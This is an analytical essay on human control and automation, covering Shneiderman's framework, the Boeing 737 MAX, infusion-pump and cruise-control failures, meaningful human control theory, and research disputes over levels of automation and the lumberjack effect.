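Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An automated system called MCAS could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the airflow. By his account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Pilots who don't know about a system like this will struggle to work out why the plane is diving, even if they can reach a switch that would stop it.

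Boeing could have added a second sensor, a page in the manual and a training session without removing any automation. By Shneiderman's own account, then, the problem was more the lack of these measures than the amount of automation. His claims about what the designers believed are also the hardest part of his account to verify.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later restatement of the framework, defines over-automation more simply, as high automation with low human control. That definition would also cover airbags, whose automation is not excessive. MCAS's automation was excessive because neither its design nor its untrained pilots could safely support it.

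Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which Shneiderman thinks we should see as design failures. The usual remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test. Some American trains have a system that stops drivers from taking curves too fast, and jet pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

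An interlock works only if its sensor is accurate. If the gauge fails to register a landing on a wet runway, the pilot cannot use reverse thrust when it is most needed. Shneiderman also concedes that bad interlocks annoy people, and mentions cars that lock their doors too often.

### Four ways to relieve pain

Shneiderman uses pain relief to show how the four combinations might work for a single task.

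| Design | Automation | Human control | How the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drip | Low | Low | A fixed amount at regular intervals |
| Machine-selected dose | High | Low | The machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors |
| Patient's trigger | Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a total limit over one to four hours |
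| Trigger with sensors | High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a suitable dose and prevents overdoses |

The third design is ordinary PCA. In the fourth, software would use data about patients and their diseases to learn how much of the drug to give. Patients could get explanations of how the pump works and why it limits the drug. Staff in a hospital control centre would monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, review records and collect data to improve the next model.

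The table does not show whose control it measures. The patient has the same trigger in the third and fourth designs, but in the fourth she can't be sure how much drug a squeeze will deliver. Unless the explanations are very good, she knows less about the machine than in the third. The control centre gives staff more control, and the diagram counts this as the same thing as patient control. With a simple drip, a doctor who sets the rate has a good deal of control even though the patient has none.

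The Singapore pumps already combine a patient's button with readings from sensors, but the control centre and the learned dosing are harder to assess. If 300 connected pumps each stopped wrongly once every 48 hours, as in the earlier invented example, the centre would receive:

300 ÷ 48 = 6.25 alerts an hour

One person could look at an alert every ten minutes, but a nurse would still have to go to the bedside. The learned dosing would have little data on the patients who matter most, because if one in 1,000 needs rescue, the records of 10,000 patients contain about ten rescues.

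Shneiderman doesn't discuss how any of the four machines would determine the strength of the drug. A nurse who hangs the wrong bag could cause an overdose with any of them, including the simple drip. The fourth design has the best chance of limiting the harm, because its sensors might detect that the patient's breathing is slowing.

### Cars in 1980, 2020 and 2040

In Shneiderman's view, the car of 1980 had modest automation and high human control, while the self-driving car of 2020 has high automation but inadequate human control. His goal for 2040 is a car with high levels of both. He expects carmakers to reach it in small steps, starting with features such as automatic braking for a vehicle just ahead. Drivers would gradually have less to do. Staff in regional centres, similar to those for air-traffic control, would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and change speed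 limits to suit the weather.

Much of the human control in 2040 would therefore belong to people outside the car. That may be a good arrangement, but drivers would not regain the control they lost in the car of 2020. It would also concentrate the work and risk a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff faced during the San Francisco power cut.

The diagram also uses a single point for "2020 self-driving cars", which covers both a Tesla on Autopilot, whose driver must be ready to take over, and a driverless taxi, whose passenger can do little more than ask it to stop. If human control means the power to intervene, the Tesla should be well above the taxi, although the taxi appears to be safer for someone who isn't paying attention.

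### Feedback, records and outside scrutiny

Shneiderman also lists measures for achieving high levels of both. Some concern what the user sees and does:

- a continuous display of whatever the user is controlling
- actions that are quick, gradual and reversible
- feedback that acknowledges each action
- signs of progress, and a report when the task is complete

Other recommendations concern the organisations that make and oversee the machines. Manufacturers should keep audit trails, detailed records like those of an aircraft's flight recorder. Their managers should invite reports of problems and review near misses. Regulators, standards bodies, auditors and insurers should provide independent oversight.

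A lift shows how well the first group can work. Its button lights up, a display shows which floor it has reached, and a tone sounds on arrival. Reversibility is harder to achieve with an opioid because nobody can take back a dose, although naloxone can counter it. Feedback also misleads if it is based on wrong information. The pump in the Caesarean case gave clear feedback on every dose, but calculated that feedback from the wrong concentration.

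Audit trails and oversight mostly help the next patient or driver. They depend on machines that keep adequate records, which that pump did not.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats argued that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but engineers had no precise account of what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, may lack information, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

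Their two conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for their actions only if the process that leads them to act responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go into the street and help a stranger, but still be unable to go.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. A system that gets one case right meets this requirement only if it would have behaved differently had those facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

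**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

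The person need not meet these conditions at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible decisions when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

### Applying both conditions to a car

The Ford that hit a stopped Honda in San Antonio had cruise control that ignored stationary vehicles when the Ford was going faster than 65 mph. The Ford would probably have slowed down if the Honda had been moving at 20 mph, but the Honda was just as much in the way standing still. The software responded to movement when it should have responded to the obstruction, much as the other software responded to snow.

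Ford could answer that the car did track the reasons of humans, because its engineers wanted it to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the user's. They accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a system passes their test. The engineers' reason is a good one only if drivers reliably deal with the stopped vehicles that the car ignores. Experiments are needed to show whether drivers do this, and the theory requires psychological evidence that they are able and motivated to do their part.

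It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. Ford's engineers knew about the 65 mph rule, but the driver probably didn't, because the manual left it out. He did have reason to know that he was responsible for watching the road. There is no record of what the engineers thought, but if they considered him responsible for avoiding stopped vehicles, they were in the position of the programmers and he was in that of the commander.

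The car would pass under a more lenient reading of the theory, because the manual warned that the cruise control could not be relied on to avoid crashes, which arguably put the driver "in a position to understand" enough. The theory doesn't specify how easily a user must be able to find out what the machine won't do, so two careful people could apply it to the same car and disagree.

### Applying them to a pump

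Tracking is clearer in the Caesarean case. The pump had to allow for the strength of the morphine in the cassette to carry out the doctor's order, but it did not respond to that strength. It also did not respond to the patient's condition, so it would have given another dose to a woman who was close to death.

A barcode reader would make the pump respond to the cassette, but stocking cassettes in only one strength would largely remove the need for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for changes to a machine's surroundings as well as to the machine. For example, they say a car that can't safely share the road with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane.

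They also give users a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. The locked pump made the check unduly difficult for the ward nurse, and a label she could read without a key would not have weakened the lock. ISMP had been raising concerns about the pump since 1996, so somebody at Abbott was probably in a position to understand the danger by the time of this death. Under the theory, responsibility may therefore trace to the company as well as to the nurse who programmed the pump.

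### Responsible people who cannot intervene

A machine can meet both conditions even when nobody can control it at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control from a distance, and well before the event. A driverless taxi could meet the conditions if it followed the relevant rules and an engineer understood its limits and accepted responsibility for it, even though the passenger couldn't steer. This is a reasonable way to decide who should answer for a crash, but it doesn't help the passenger avoid one.

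Passing the test also does not make a machine good. When a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks his reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

Researchers have begun to apply the theory to drivers. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work towards design requirements for cars that a person or a computer can drive, such as Teslas with Autopilot. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) draws on interviews with people who used a test version of Full Self-Driving. The better the system tracked their reasons, the safer they tended to feel and the more they trusted it, with notable exceptions.

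Feeling safe is weak evidence of being safe. In Volvo's track experiments, all the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car. A driver could stop checking a system that follows his wishes nearly all the time.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a better test, which records both what drivers do and how much control they feel they have. Volunteers in a simulator overtake on a two-lane road in dangerous situations while the car controls its own speed. In one mode, the driver and the car share the steering through forces on the wheel. In the other, they take turns steering. The method can reveal drivers who feel in control but respond badly. However, it covers only the driver, so it can't test whether responsibility can be traced to a designer.

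### Whether more automation lowers control

Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Until they have them, saying that a car has "inadequate human control" is a matter of judgement. It is also unclear whether control and automation can vary independently in practice. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley writes that as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, the people overseeing it know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over.

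The best-known evidence comes from defenders of the levels that Shneiderman wants to replace. Christopher Wickens and others refined the old scale by separating four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They predicted that more automation would help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed. They called this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported the prediction, finding that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that people knew less about the situation and coped worse with failures.

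Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. Across those four and their own study in a nuclear control-room simulator, routine performance improved with automation in one, got worse in another and showed no clear trend in the other three. They also report that several airlines had tried rigid levels of automation and abandoned them, because pilots switch individual functions on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. Nobody at a workshop of oil-drilling engineers said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

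The nuclear study became the main test of the lumberjack effect with real operators. Licensed crews used four versions of a computerised system for running test procedures, ranging from manual to highly automated. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and their awareness of the situation seemed to improve. If that result holds up, it would support Shneiderman's view that skilled people can use more automation without losing control of the process.

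Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections in 2020:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant, while the automated procedure system kept working.
- The awareness test covered which readings were important, and not what the readings were.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.
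- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance.

The first objection is the most serious. A stuck valve is like a hazard on the road, and good automation should help with it. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, as happened to Volvo's volunteers when the car failed to brake. The second objection is nearly as strong, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues still accept that the effect is unproven in complex workplaces, and Jamieson and Skraaning have since published replies.

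In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argues that simplifying and elaborating the model can answer some of the criticisms. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will fix it. They mainly object to using levels to predict how well people will perform. SAE International's levels have a more modest use, which is to set out who is supposed to do what. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that these levels leave out automatic emergency braking, so a car's level doesn't show whether it will stop for an obstacle that its driver has missed.

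### Controls that nobody is using

The driver in San Antonio had a steering wheel and a brake pedal within reach, but most of his attention was on a screen, so extra controls would not have helped him. Shneiderman leaves two difficult questions open for future work: what to do about skills that fade when automation takes over, and how people can stay vigilant when they have less to do.

His favourable examples mostly don't raise either question. Someone using a thermostat or a camera doesn't have to catch a rare failure within seconds, and can try again if the result is bad. A lift passenger chooses the floor, but backup systems keep her safe whether or not she is paying attention. These examples show that automation and control can increase together when the person doesn't have to supervise the automated part, but they provide little evidence about a driver who does.

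The gradual route to 2040 could make the loss of skill worse. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, warns of a paradox in which drivers lose the skill to handle moderately difficult hazards faster than engineers can automate them. As an invented example, suppose drivers with no automation cope with 95 of every 100 such hazards. Ten years later, cars handle 20 of the 100 by themselves, but drivers who are out of practice cope with only 70% of the rest:

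20 + 0.70 × 80 = 76

Although the cars have improved, people and cars together now handle 19 fewer hazards. To match the original 95, the drivers would have to handle 75 of the remaining 80, or about 94%, almost the same rate as when they drove all the time.

One possible remedy is adaptive automation, which does more or less of the work as conditions or the operator's workload change. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that it generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. It also helped them recognise failures and recover from them, though the research was limited. A car could hand the steering to the driver for a few minutes in every half-hour on an easy stretch of road. The driver would find it harder to fall asleep and would keep some feel for the car, but would still get no practice at swerving around a stopped vehicle.
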